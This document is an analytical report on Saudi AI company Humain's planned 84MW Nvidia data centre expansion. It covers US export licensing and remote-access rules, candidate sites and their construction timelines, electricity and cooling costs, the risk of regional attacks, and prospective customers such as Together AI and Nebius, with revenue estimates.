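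The larger change affects what Humain may do with the chips after they arrive. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a GPU could therefore rent one in another country, unless the data centre's licence conditions prohibited it.

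The new rule narrows this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts offering such access later. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

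The threshold is low compared with the size of the plan. It equals about 220 of phase one's GPUs, or 28 servers. For Rubin it is about 86 GPUs, so one NVL72 rack stays under the threshold and two exceed it. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that work together as one system, so Humain could not stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's capacity across linked sites.

Humain Cloud will have to find out who ultimately owns its larger customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control. Companies that already provided significant computing to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue doing so.

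This could affect Humain's relationship with MiniMax, the Chinese developer that built Humain's humain-m3 model. Humain would probably need a licence for MiniMax to train a successor on more than two Rubin racks in Saudi Arabia. This part of the rule would not apply if MiniMax trained the model on its own machines elsewhere and delivered it finished.

BIS has also threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions, a worse position in the export control system, and temporary bans on exports to the companies involved. A violation by another Saudi data centre could therefore make it harder for Humain to get later shipments, even if Humain had met the conditions placed on it.

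### A US customer on Saudi soil

American companies get no general exemption in Saudi Arabia, though they do in several other countries. The table shows how the published rules treat local and American companies.

| Destination | Local company | Company with US headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| UAE | Needs a licence unless BIS has approved it by name | No licence for eight named companies and their subsidiaries; others can apply for approval |
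| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Needs a licence | No licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements |

The November rule exempts American companies only in the five newly added countries. A US company would therefore need a licence to receive Rubin GPUs in Saudi Arabia but not in Malaysia, even though BIS considers Malaysia risky enough to add to the list.

If the plan's unnamed US customer is one of the eight companies on the UAE list, BIS has already judged it fit to receive advanced chips in a neighbouring country. That may make a Saudi licence easier to obtain, but a licence would still be required.

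The customer's role could matter more for the 35,000 ceiling. The department approved purchases by Humain, and its statement did not cover equipment that Humain hosts for someone else. If the customer buys the racks itself and rents space and power from Humain, the exporter could seek a separate licence that leaves Humain's allowance untouched. If Humain buys the racks and rents out the computing, the racks would more naturally count against its own allowance. The customer's 15,000 GPUs equal the entire ceiling on the TPP measure, so both companies have a strong reason to prefer a separate licence.

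Humain has not disclosed who will own these machines. The parties have good reason to settle that early, because the export licence application has to identify who receives the equipment and who uses it.

### The dispute over chip sales to the Gulf

The Commerce Department presented the 2025 approvals as a way to promote "continued American AI dominance". In a policy memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman describes them as part of a strategy of "Compute Diplomacy", in which Washington uses access to chips to build alliances, and as a precedent for future dealings on AI. A country that builds its data centres around Nvidia hardware will also need American software, spare parts and new generations of chips, and Washington can set conditions each time it grants a new licence.

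This argument is persuasive for hardware but weaker for the software that runs on it. Humain operates American chips and still went to a Chinese developer for its Arabic model. The US government's influence also depends on its willingness to refuse a licence, which becomes harder once American companies have customers and revenue in the kingdom. The UAE's new status is an example of how controls can loosen, since approved companies there no longer have to request permission each time.

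Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to that change because of reported concerns about technology reaching China. She also pointed out that an Emirati royal behind G42 and the investment company MGX had secretly bought a 49% stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, Freifeld reported. Warren called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the security risks, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). She was criticizing the UAE decision, and only her concern about technology reaching China also applies to Saudi Arabia.

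Diversion can take two forms, which need different safeguards. The first is physically moving chips to China. This would be difficult with NVL72 racks because they need a specially equipped building, and inspectors could count all 292 fairly easily. Phase one's 750 servers are a greater risk because they fit into ordinary data centres. BIS can require reports on where the servers are, but someone would have to check those reports for them to be useful.

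Remote use is harder to detect because no equipment moves. Earlier licences for companies such as G42 were contentious partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers, according to Freifeld. The government responded to this problem with the November rule, which gives BIS a power over rented computing that it had not claimed before. The licence requirement depends on what a seller knows, which is a weakness because a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary. Humain would then have to identify the real user from ownership records and patterns of use.

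One advantage of Saudi Arabia's stricter status is that US officials can still debate each licence application to supply Humain, and can ask about past customers before they approve more chips. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the UAE's new arrangement left no more room for debate within the administration. However, licensing also brings delay and uncertainty to a project whose largest delivery is planned by June 2027.

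Another objection is that GPUs installed in the Gulf are unavailable to data centres in the United States. BIS responded to this concern by promising that the UAE's access would not compromise "U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", and the UAE's matching investments are meant to offset the loss. The Commerce Department's 2025 statement on Humain contains no comparable commitment from Saudi Arabia.

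The loss would be minor in this case, because phase two is small compared with Nscale's order and an American company would use most of the GPUs. Moving them abroad could even give that company more computing power if it has money for GPUs but no American site with enough electricity. The objection is stronger against Humain's target of 600,000 GPUs, which is well above the 2025 approval however the chips are counted.

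## Buildings, electricity, cooling and the risk of attack

Humain has few buildings that could hold phase two by mid-2027. The best match for the US customer is a 50MW data centre that Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a Saudi technology contractor, should finish around March 2027. The 20MW that Humain Cloud wants by July or August has no obvious site yet. Electricity should be cheap by international standards, but Riyadh's summers make cooling harder. There is also a risk of attack, since drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in neighbouring countries in March 2026.

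### Where the 84MW could go

Humain has not named a site for the plan, so the last column of this table is inferred from capacity and timing. Dates marked "calculated" are the date the building contract was signed or reported plus the length of the contract.

| Site | Capacity | Stage in late 2026 | Opening | Ready by June 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halls rented from MIS | Not disclosed | Hosting contracts awarded in October 2025 and June 2026 | Not disclosed | Probably, for phase one |
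| Humain's first Riyadh and Dammam sites | Up to 100MW each | Humain broke ground in 2025 | Planned for the second quarter of 2026 | Possibly, if they have free space |
| MIS contract, original part | 50MW | Under construction | About March 2027 (calculated) | Probably |
| MIS contract, added part | 200MW | Humain placing orders | About February 2028 for two of the orders (calculated) | No |
| Center3 site, Riyadh | 16.2MW, later 50MW | Contractors chosen | About February 2028 (calculated) | No |
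| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100MW, option for 200MW | Out to tender | Probably 2028 | No |
| Oxagon, Red Sea coast | 100MW at first | Under construction | 2028 | No |

The MIS building's completion date depends on when the contract period began. *MIS signs SAR 1.88 bn deal with HUMAIN* (Ismail, 2026) reported the contract on 5 March 2026, and Zawya gives its length as 12 months. Counted from then, the building would be finished in March 2027, three months before the US customer's target. But MIS received its "Work Order No. 1", for the same 50MW, only on 1 October, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Al-Moammar Receives First Work Order Under HUMAIN Agreement* (2026). If the 12 months run from that order, the building will not be finished until October 2027.

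The earlier date is more likely. The work order is worth more than 148% of MIS's 2025 revenue, or about 1.88 billion Saudi riyals (SAR). The March contract had the same value, so the order seems to formalise work the companies had already agreed. Akhbaar24's *إم آي إس" تستلم أمر العمل الأول من "هيوماين" بقدرة 50 ميغاواط* reports that the project has affected MIS's accounts since the second quarter of 2026, so MIS was probably at work long before October. MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal* reports that the original part kept its schedule when Humain enlarged the contract.

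Humain made that enlargement in late August, raising the total from 50MW to 250MW, to be built in phases, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026). Most of the extra 200MW will come too late for the 84MW plan. MIS received orders 3 and 4 on 10 October, with 16 months to carry out each, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *إم آي إس" تتلقى أمري عمل من "هيوماين* (2026). Sixteen months from that date is February 2028.

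Judging by the contract values, the added 200MW probably consists of four orders of 50MW. Al-Eqtisadiah puts the enlarged contract at more than 689% of MIS's 2025 revenue, and orders 3 and 4 at more than 135% each. Subtracting the first order's 148% leaves 541%, almost exactly four times 135%. Order 2 must have come at about the same time as the others, and MIS would have to finish it in ten months for it to serve Humain Cloud by August 2027.

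Even if the first 50MW is ready in March, the schedule is tight. Humain allows about 240kW per rack, so the US customer needs about 208 Vera Rubin racks. Installing, connecting and testing them between early March and the end of June means completing about 13 a week. A three-month construction delay would use up the whole margin. The building also has to provide 50MW of IT load. If the 50MW includes cooling, a PUE of 1.2 would leave only 42MW for the computers.

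Phase one is easier to place because its servers can go into existing halls, and Humain already rents some. In October 2025 MIS won a SAR 51.2 million contract to host a high-density AI cluster for Humain, according to Argaam's *MIS wins SAR 51.2M project with HUMAIN* (2025). A much larger hosting contract followed on 22 June 2026. Mubasher's *MIS, HUMAIN collaborate to boost Saudi tech sector* puts its value at more than 30% of MIS's 2025 revenue. That share is about SAR 380 million, or $88 million without value-added tax. At an assumed rent of $150 per kilowatt per month, $88 million would pay for 14MW for about three and a half years. The contract is therefore large enough for phase one, although nothing published links the two.

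Humain's first two sites could in theory hold all the equipment. In August 2025 its chief executive expected Riyadh and Dammam to launch in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). But when Humain Cloud launched that September, it was running 1.1MW of Nvidia systems, about 1% of the maximum planned for one site. If both sites did open at full size, they are either filled with other equipment or mostly empty, in which case it is hard to see why Humain would order so many new buildings. A partial opening seems more plausible.

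The remaining projects are too late:

- Center3, a subsidiary of the telecom company STC, is developing a Riyadh site with Humain. Its first phase has an IT load of 16.2MW and a 16-month building schedule, MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026) reported on 6 October. The finished site will have one standard hall of 5MW and four high-density halls of 11.2MW, so the first phase is probably the standard hall and one of the others.
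- Al-Saad was still out to tender in mid-October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Even a contractor who started that week and matched the 12 months of the MIS contract would finish in October 2027.
- At Oxagon, the industrial part of the Neom development, Humain and the developer DataVolt expect the first 100MW in 2028, MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported. An opening in late 2027 would also miss the plan's dates. Under DataVolt's agreement with Neom from February 2025, a first phase of 1.5GW was due by 2028. That is now the planned size of the whole campus.
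- Humain has chosen a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6GW campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The contractor joined under "early contractor involvement", an arrangement in which a builder helps with the design before the parties settle the full price, so this campus is at an early stage.

This leaves Humain Cloud's 20MW, which will most likely go into more rented space. Zawya reports that MIS has also been expanding existing data centres for an investment fund since late 2025, starting with 72MW. Some of that could be ready in time. Otherwise Humain Cloud would have to share the 50MW building with the US customer, or wait.

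The MIS, Center3, Al-Saad and Oxagon projects total 500MW. All of Saudi Arabia had 467MW of data centre capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68MW in 2021, according to Hancock (2026), in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*. Building so much at once is risky because the projects will compete for electricians, cooling engineers and equipment, and a shortage on one project could delay the others.

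### From the grid to the rack

Electricity passes through several stages before it reaches a GPU, and each needs its own equipment:

1. **Connection.** The grid company checks that its network can carry the new load and builds a high-voltage line or cable to the site. High voltage lets a cable carry the same power with less current and smaller losses.
2. **Substation.** Large transformers at the site reduce the voltage so that the electricity can go to individual buildings.
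3. **Backup.** Batteries take over within a fraction of a second if the grid fails and carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start.
4. **Distribution.** Smaller transformers reduce the voltage again, and metal bars or cables bring the power to each rack. Power supplies in the rack convert it to the direct current that chips use.
5. **Cooling.** Pumps, fans and often chillers carry the heat outside. They run on the same supply and need backup too, since a rack drawing over 200kW overheats quickly without coolant.

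The grid connection and substation usually take longest. The grid company may need land for a new line, and large transformers have often taken two years or more to arrive because manufacturers worldwide have full order books. Generators and high-voltage switches can take over a year. The halls are quicker, at 12 and 16 months in Humain's contracts.

A 12-month building contract can therefore only work if somebody arranged the grid connection well in advance, or if the site is next to a substation with spare capacity. The most important unknown about the MIS building's schedule is which of these applies. The grid loan that Humain signed in November 2026 is too late to help this building, since a substation ordered then would hardly be working by June. The loan makes more sense for the later sites, where Humain still has time to build the connection before the halls.

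Power generation is a smaller concern. At a PUE of 1.2, the whole plan needs about 101MW, or roughly 0.14% of Saudi Arabia's peak demand of more than 70GW, and the country can easily generate that much extra. It is less certain that a particular substation in Riyadh can deliver 60MW to one address on an August afternoon, when air conditioners push demand to its yearly peak.

Full backup for 101MW would take 34 diesel generators of 3MW each, plus spares. A customer that mainly trains models might accept less, because training software regularly saves its progress and can resume from the last copy after a power cut. A service that answers users' requests has to keep running during the cut. Humain would therefore have to know which type of work the US customer plans to do before ordering the generators.

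### What the electricity costs

Electricity for the 84MW plan would probably cost $30 million to $50 million a year. Saudi Arabia regulates electricity prices, and in 2018 it set the industrial tariff at 18 halalas (4.8 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. Large commercial users paid 30 halalas (8 cents). Humain has not disclosed which tariff it pays, so the table shows the bill at both, assuming the 84MW is IT load and excluding value-added tax.

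| Average load and PUE | Yearly bill at 18 halalas | Yearly bill at 30 halalas |
|---|---|---|
| 70% load, PUE of 1.2 | $30 million | $49 million |
| 70% load, PUE of 1.4 | $35 million | $58 million |
| Full load, PUE of 1.2 | $42 million | $71 million |
| Full load, PUE of 1.4 | $49 million | $82 million |

The choice of tariff matters more than cooling efficiency. At full load and a PUE of 1.2, each additional cent per kilowatt-hour would add almost $9 million a year to the electricity bill.

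The $42 million comes to about 18 cents per GPU-hour (one GPU used for one hour) across 27,000 GPUs. At the commercial tariff it would be 30 cents. Cheap electricity is part of the kingdom's pitch to data centre customers, Hancock writes, but a company will not choose where to rent expensive GPUs based on a saving of a few cents per hour. Getting a large power connection a year earlier than in the United States could be worth much more.

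Saudi Arabia generates most of its electricity from natural gas and oil, and a small but growing share from solar power. The low tariff depends on government policy as well as the country's oil and gas reserves, because the state also sets the price power stations pay for fuel. The state raised electricity prices sharply for many users in 2018 and could do so again, so a customer signing for several years would want to know who bears that risk. Oxagon is meant to use renewable energy, according to MEED, but there is no similar promise for any of the sites that could be ready by June 2027.

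### Cooling in the Saudi climate

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so computers drawing 84MW give off nearly 84MW of heat day and night. Heat only flows by itself from something warmer to something cooler, so the cooling method depends on how the temperature of the air or liquid entering the machines compares with the temperature outside.

Air-cooled servers normally take in air at no more than about 27°C. On summer afternoons in Riyadh the outside air often reaches 43°C or more, so it cannot cool them directly. The operator needs chillers, which work like large refrigerators and use electricity to move heat from inside the building to the hotter air outside. The hotter it is outside, the more electricity they use to remove the same amount of heat. The 750 servers in phase one would need this cooling if Humain buys the air-cooled version.

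Vera Rubin racks are better suited to the climate because they accept liquid at 45°C. A dry cooler, which is a large radiator with fans, can supply liquid a few degrees warmer than the surrounding air. If the difference is 8°C, dry coolers alone can keep the liquid at 45°C until the outside air reaches 37°C. In Riyadh that covers the winter, most of spring and autumn, and many summer nights. On summer afternoons the operator has to add chillers or cool the incoming air by evaporating water.

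Evaporative cooling works well in Riyadh because the air is dry, but water is scarce. The city has no river and gets much of its supply from desalination plants on the Gulf coast, about 400km away and 600 metres lower. Evaporating a cubic metre of water removes roughly 0.7 megawatt-hours of heat. If Humain removed all the heat from 84MW this way, it would need about 3,000 cubic metres a day, or more than a million a year. Cooling towers use more because they have to flush out the salt that evaporation leaves behind. Using evaporation only in the hottest fifth of the year would cut the annual total to around 220,000 cubic metres.

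Data centres at the coastal sites, Dammam and Oxagon, can use seawater for cooling through heat exchangers, but the humid air there makes evaporative cooling less effective. Throughout the kingdom, dust clogs filters and coats radiators, so operators have to clean them more often than in a temperate country.

Nvidia's expected PUE of 1.1 for Vera Rubin is a design figure. The average PUE that operators report in global industry surveys has stayed between about 1.5 and 1.6 for years, though those surveys include many old, air-cooled buildings. A new liquid-cooled hall in Riyadh should do much better than that, but probably not as well as the same hall in a cool climate. For phase two's 70MW, the difference between a PUE of 1.1 and 1.4 is 21MW, more than all of phase one.

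PUE is also usually a yearly average, while the grid connection must be large enough for the hottest hour. A hall that averages 1.2 could reach 1.4 on an August afternoon when every chiller is running. Humain would then need a connection of about 118MW for the 84MW plan, even though it would rarely use the last 17MW. Humain could instead slow the GPUs for a few hours on the hottest days. The lower-power setting of the Vera Rubin racks makes this practical, if the customer's contract allows it.

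### The attacks on Gulf data centres

In early March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain. Hancock describes this as the first time military attacks had directly targeted and disrupted the data centres of a major American technology company.

AWS had to move its customers' work to other regions, and it expected recovery to be "prolonged, given the nature of the physical damage involved". Cloud companies divide a region into separate sites so that if one fails, the others can take over. This protects customers well against fires and power cuts, which rarely affect two sites at once, but an attacker can hit several on the same day.

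Moving the work elsewhere would be harder for Humain's customers than it was for Amazon's. Hancock cites Saudi rules on data sovereignty and personal data protection as a reason for demand in the kingdom. A government body that rents from Humain Cloud because its data has to stay in the country cannot switch to a data centre in Europe during an attack. The US customer may be freer to move, but it would need 15,000 spare Rubin GPUs somewhere else. Its GPUs at Humain would most likely all be in one 50MW building, where a single strike on the substation or the cooling plant could stop all of them.

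None of the three damaged data centres was in Saudi Arabia, and Humain told Bloomberg at the start of September that its timeline was on track despite the war. Its contracts partly support this. Humain and MIS signed their 50MW contract in the same week of March as the strikes or shortly after, and made it five times larger in August, so Humain evidently did not see the danger as a reason to stop building. But a state-backed company may accept risks that a foreign customer would not, and Hancock expects the geopolitical situation to make long-term customers harder to secure.

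Location changes the risk but does not remove it. Dammam is across a narrow stretch of water from Bahrain and about 60km from the Abqaiq oil plant, which drones and missiles hit in 2019. Riyadh is about 400km inland, which gives air defences more time. But it depends on desalinated water from the Gulf coast, so an attack on the coast could affect cooling in Riyadh without hitting a data centre. Oxagon is on the opposite side of the country from Iran, but it will open too late for this plan.

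Insurance is another obstacle. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so the owner of the GPUs needs separate cover, which becomes more expensive after attacks like those in March. If the US customer buys its own racks, it would have to find this cover itself or ask Humain to carry the risk. Humain's lenders will probably require the cover if Humain owns the racks.

The region was still unsettled in the autumn. In late August a US blockade was preventing Iran from importing petrol, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. In September MEED covered how risks in the Strait of Hormuz were affecting investment in Gulf ports, and in October it covered the war's effect on spending in the UAE.

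Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz matters for the plan's schedule even if nobody attacks a data centre again. GPUs are valuable enough to send by air, but transformers, generators and chillers are heavy and normally travel by sea. Ships have to pass through the strait to reach Dammam, the closest large port to Riyadh. Humain's contractors could instead use Jeddah, on the Red Sea, and truck the equipment about 950km across the country. That route is slower and more expensive, and the schedule leaves little time for delays, with the building due in March and the racks by June.

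## Who will use the computers

An American company that Humain has not named would take 50MW of the planned 84MW, but the contract is still unsigned. The other 34MW will probably go to Humain Cloud, whose Nvidia cluster had only about 470 GPUs when it launched in September 2026. Humain says more than 90% of that cluster is in use, but the same customers would fill less than 4% of the GPUs the cloud should have by late 2027. To fill the rest, the cloud would need many smaller customers that Humain has not announced.

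### Leasing a block or renting by the hour

Humain can lease a large block of capacity to one customer for years, as it intends to do with the 50MW. It can also rent its machines to many customers by the hour or month through Humain Cloud.

Block leases in this industry usually require the customer to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. Humain's main risk is that the customer stops paying, or leaves when the lease ends and the GPUs are several years old.

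Humain bears most of the risk of idle GPUs in Humain Cloud, because it cannot sell unused hours later. Customers who reserve GPUs for a month or a year take on some of this risk, usually in return for a lower price. The cloud would have about 12,500 GPUs at its planned size, so a drop of ten percentage points in utilisation would leave another 10.9 million GPU-hours unsold each year. At an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, that is $44 million in lost revenue.

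The table shows who usually bears these risks. It splits block leases into three types because either side can own the GPUs and the two can also share revenue.

| Arrangement | Owner of the GPUs | Who pays for idle GPUs | Who runs the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of space and power | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Block of GPUs at a fixed price | Humain | Customer, until the lease ends | Customer |
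| Block of GPUs with shared revenue | Humain | Both, unless the customer guarantees a minimum | Customer |
| Humain Cloud | Humain | Humain, except for reserved GPUs | Humain, apart from customers' own models and applications |

A block customer typically installs its own operating system, scheduling software and models. Humain's staff would handle power, cooling and broken parts, and would not need a login. They would still have physical access to the machines, and the data would be in Saudi Arabia. Recent Nvidia GPUs can encrypt data while they process it, which limits what the building's operator can read, but the customer has to set this up.

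Humain Cloud customers give up more control. The service runs on Humain's Sovereign Cloud Stack, software that also hosts AI models for customers, according to Middle East AI News. Humain manages the platform, so customers have to trust its administrators and security. The main attraction for a Saudi ministry is that the operator is local and subject to Saudi law. That may lead a foreign AI developer to insist on a separate block, since anyone who copies a model's parameters can run the model without paying to develop it.

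### The unnamed US customer

Little is known about this customer beyond its nationality, the 50MW of Vera Rubin systems and the June 2027 target. It is unclear whether the company develops AI models or rents computing to others, how long it would remain a customer, and whether it has paid a deposit.

The customer cannot be identified by elimination, because Humain deals with too many American companies. Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop* lists partnerships with Amazon, xAI, Microsoft and the startup Together AI. The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026) reports that Humain will also host the models of Reflection AI, another American developer, and that the two are exploring an offtake agreement, in which Reflection AI would commit to taking computing capacity. The customer could equally be a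 company that has never announced any dealings with Humain.

An American company might want computers in Saudi Arabia because of local opposition to data centres at home. Vipul Ved Prakash, Together AI's chief executive, told the New York Times that this opposition was leading to cancellations and moratoriums in the United States. In a March Gallup poll cited by Gizmodo, 48% of Americans strongly opposed new data centres in their area and 7% strongly favoured them.

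An extra tenth of a second of delay due to distance makes little difference to a training run that lasts for weeks, but people in California would notice it in a voice assistant. The customer is therefore more likely to use the computers in Saudi Arabia to train models, process large batches of data, or serve users in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

If the customer withdrew, Humain could probably find another tenant for a finished hall with working Vera Rubin racks while American capacity is short. The new tenant might need its own export licence, though, and Humain would pay for the idle months if it had already bought the GPUs. Moving the racks to Humain Cloud would be harder, because Humain would then need cloud customers for about 27,000 GPUs instead of 12,500.

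### Together AI's 250MW

On 31 August 2026, Together AI announced a partnership with Humain that includes a new 250MW data centre in Saudi Arabia, three times the size of the 84MW plan. It is Humain's largest announced agreement with an American cloud company. Together AI, founded in San Francisco in 2022, runs open-source AI models and rents computing to more than a million developers.

Together AI would use 120,000 of Humain's chips, Techstrong IT reports. Humain planned to deliver the first 7,000 by November and the rest in 2027, which would roughly triple Together AI's data centre capacity. Together AI would pay Humain part of the revenue, so Humain would share the risk of idle machines unless the contract guarantees it a minimum payment. Neither company has disclosed such a guarantee.

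Most of these chips are probably not Vera Rubin. Dividing 250MW among 120,000 chips gives 2.1kW each, while a Vera Rubin rack needs 2.6kW per GPU even at its efficient setting. Together AI describes Humain's infrastructure as "multi-chip" in its press release and names no chipmaker, so the order could include AMD hardware. Phase one of the 84MW plan has only 6,000 chips, so it could not have supplied all 7,000 due by November.

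It is hard to tell how this agreement overlaps with Humain's other projects, because several of them are also 250MW. The enlarged MIS building contract is for 250MW, and Humain, AMD and Cisco want to add the same capacity from 2027. Humain also expects its Riyadh and Dammam sites to reach a total of 250MW by early 2027, according to Techstrong IT. Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI for Saudi Arabia AI infrastructure* treats the Together AI and AMD projects as separate. It is unclear from published sources whether MIS is building Together AI's data centre. If it is, Together AI may have a claim on the 50MW building that best fits the unnamed US customer's schedule.

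The agreement is also weaker evidence of outside demand than its size suggests, because Aramco has a stake in both the supplier and the customer. The oil company now owns 49% of Humain. Its investment arm, Aramco Ventures, led Together AI's $800 million funding round in July, Middle East AI News reported. Together AI has a large business and needs the computing power, but part of the money it pays Humain could have come from Aramco.

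### Nebius and the recurring 50MW

On 22 October, the day the 84MW plan became public, Humain also announced an agreement with Nebius, an AI cloud company based in the Netherlands. Nebius would take up to 50MW at Oxagon, half of the site's first 100MW. As the unnamed US customer would also take 50MW, it is tempting to treat the two as one deal. They are almost certainly separate:

- **Nationality.** The National described the customer as American, and Nebius is Dutch.
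- **Date.** The American company's target is June 2027. Oxagon will open in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).
- **Secrecy.** Humain had no obvious reason to hide the name of a customer that it announced the same day.

However, Nebius sometimes builds for American companies. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey*, a site entry based on satellite images, lists Nebius as the owner and Microsoft as the user of a data centre with an IT capacity of 50MW. An American company could similarly be the final user of Nebius's space at Oxagon, though the dates would still not match.

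Deals for 50MW are common. Amazon and Humain plan to offer up to 50MW in a Saudi "AI Zone" by 2028, according to *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026), a notice from the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT). Nebius signed for 50MW with AIB Data Centers three weeks before the Oxagon announcement, and MIS's first order from Humain is also for 50MW. Companies often buy data centre capacity in round numbers, so a match at 50MW is much weaker evidence than a match at, say, 47.3MW would be.

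The Nebius agreement is also at an early stage. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* calls it a "preliminary framework agreement", whereas Nebius's deal with AIB was binding, according to dpa-AFX's *Nebius Signs 50 MW Deal With AIB Data Centers* (2026). A representative of DataVolt, Humain's partner at Oxagon, said talks with Nebius had reached an advanced stage, which suggests that the companies have more to negotiate.

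Nebius plans to install Nvidia-based computing in the halls it rents, according to ServerNews' *Nebius арендует до 50 МВт в дата-центре в городе будущего Неом* (2026). If Nebius buys the GPUs itself, Humain and DataVolt would earn rent on a building and avoid the risk of owning chips. But in July Nebius (2026) introduced a second business model in which a partner provides the capacity and Nebius provides the software and customers. Nebius has not said whether that model applies at Oxagon.

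The table compares the agreements with the planned expansion of Humain Cloud.

| User | Capacity | Planned timing | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed US customer | 50MW | June 2027 | Final agreement outstanding in October |
| Together AI | 250MW | First chips by November 2026, the rest in 2027 | Partnership announced, full terms undisclosed |
| Nebius | Up to 50MW | In phases from the fourth quarter of 2027 | Preliminary framework |
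| Reflection AI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Exploring offtake |
| Humain Cloud | 1.1MW, growing to 35.1MW | By mid-2027 or shortly after | First cluster in use |

### Humain Cloud's first customers

Humain launched its cloud around 1 September 2026 at LEAP, an annual technology exhibition in Riyadh. The cloud runs on the same HGX B300 systems as phase one. Ismail reported that the Saudi Ministry of Commerce is one of the cloud's first customers and uses it for regulatory inspections, fraud detection and business registration.

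Middle East AI News takes the utilisation of over 90% as confirmation that demand for data centre capacity exceeds supply. This is weak evidence because the cluster is small. At 1.1MW it has about 470 GPUs, or 59 servers, so 90% is roughly 420 GPUs, which a single company could use to train a medium-sized model. Humain also decides how many GPUs to install before it opens a service, and it can easily fill a small cluster with customers who signed up in advance.

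The planned expansion would increase the cloud's power 32-fold, from 1.1MW to 35.1MW. Its 4-bit computing speed would rise about 47-fold because Rubin GPUs are faster.

Ordinary government work would not fill Humain's cloud quickly. One HGX B300 server can hold a model with a trillion parameters, so a ministry that uses AI to check applications and flag suspicious companies may need only a few servers. If each customer used ten servers, Humain would need more than 150 customers to fill 12,500 GPUs. Customers that train their own models would fill the cloud much faster, and so would a large company such as Aramco, which has a financial interest in Humain's success.

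Humain hopes to sell to the government, banks, hospitals, manufacturers, and energy and telecom companies. Its privacy and data sovereignty argument should appeal to all of them, but Amazon will soon be a strong competitor to Humain. Amazon planned to open its first Saudi cloud region in December 2026, which would let customers keep their data in the kingdom while using software that many of them already know. Amazon is also Humain's partner, so the two may divide some of the market.

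Humain's own AMD systems could draw customers away from its Nvidia machines too. On 31 August, Humain, AMD and Cisco said that the first of these systems were serving customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad, according to Fast Company Middle East's *LEAP 2026 marks progress for Saudi Arabia’s AI infrastructure*. Customers switching to AMD would not hurt Humain's total sales, but it could leave some of the Nvidia GPUs in the 84MW plan unused.

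### What a megawatt can earn

Together AI's sales forecast is the best public clue to what this capacity might be worth. It expects the Humain partnership to bring in more than $5 billion a year, as Washington Examiner's *American AI startup to set up camp in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported. The arithmetic is:

- $5 billion ÷ 250MW = $20 million per megawatt a year
- 300 GPUs per megawatt × 8,760 hours = 2.63 million GPU-hours a year
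- $20 million ÷ 2.63 million = about $7.60 per GPU-hour

Phase two of the 84MW plan would have 300 GPUs per megawatt, so each of Humain's Rubin GPUs would have to earn $7.60 an hour to match Together AI's forecast per megawatt. Together AI would have 480 chips per megawatt and would need only about $4.80 per chip-hour. Both figures assume customers pay for every hour of the year. If they paid for 70% of the hours, Humain would need $10.90 and Together AI $6.80.

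In 2025, specialist cloud companies typically charged about $4 to $6 per hour for a B200, an earlier Blackwell GPU, without a long contract. The largest cloud companies charged more, and customers who signed for several years paid less. Those prices were a year old by late 2026, and rents for newer chips may have risen or fallen a lot since then. Together AI's $4.80 still seems ordinary by comparison, though selling every hour at that price would be difficult.

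A Rubin GPU has about 2.6 times the 4-bit speed of one in an HGX B300, so $7.60 on Rubin buys as much 4-bit computing as about $2.90 on the older chip. The price looks high but could be cheap for a customer whose software makes good use of the new hardware. A customer training in 16-bit would gain much less.

The $5 billion is Together AI's expected sales, not Humain's income. The press release calls it "gross annualized revenue". "Gross" normally means before subtracting costs and any share for Humain. "Annualized" usually means that a company takes its sales from a shorter period, such as its best month, and scales them up to a full year, so actual sales in the first twelve months could be much lower. Together AI also sells software and access to finished models, which can bring in more money than renting out the same GPUs on their own.

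Humain's income from the unnamed US customer could be several times higher under some types of contract than under others. The next table gives rough yearly income for 50MW and 15,000 GPUs. The prices and Humain's share are assumptions, since none of these terms are public.

| Type of contract | Assumption | Humain's yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| Customer owns the GPUs and rents space and power | $150 per kilowatt per month | $90 million |
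| Humain leases the GPUs at a fixed price | $4 per GPU-hour, paid for every hour | $530 million |
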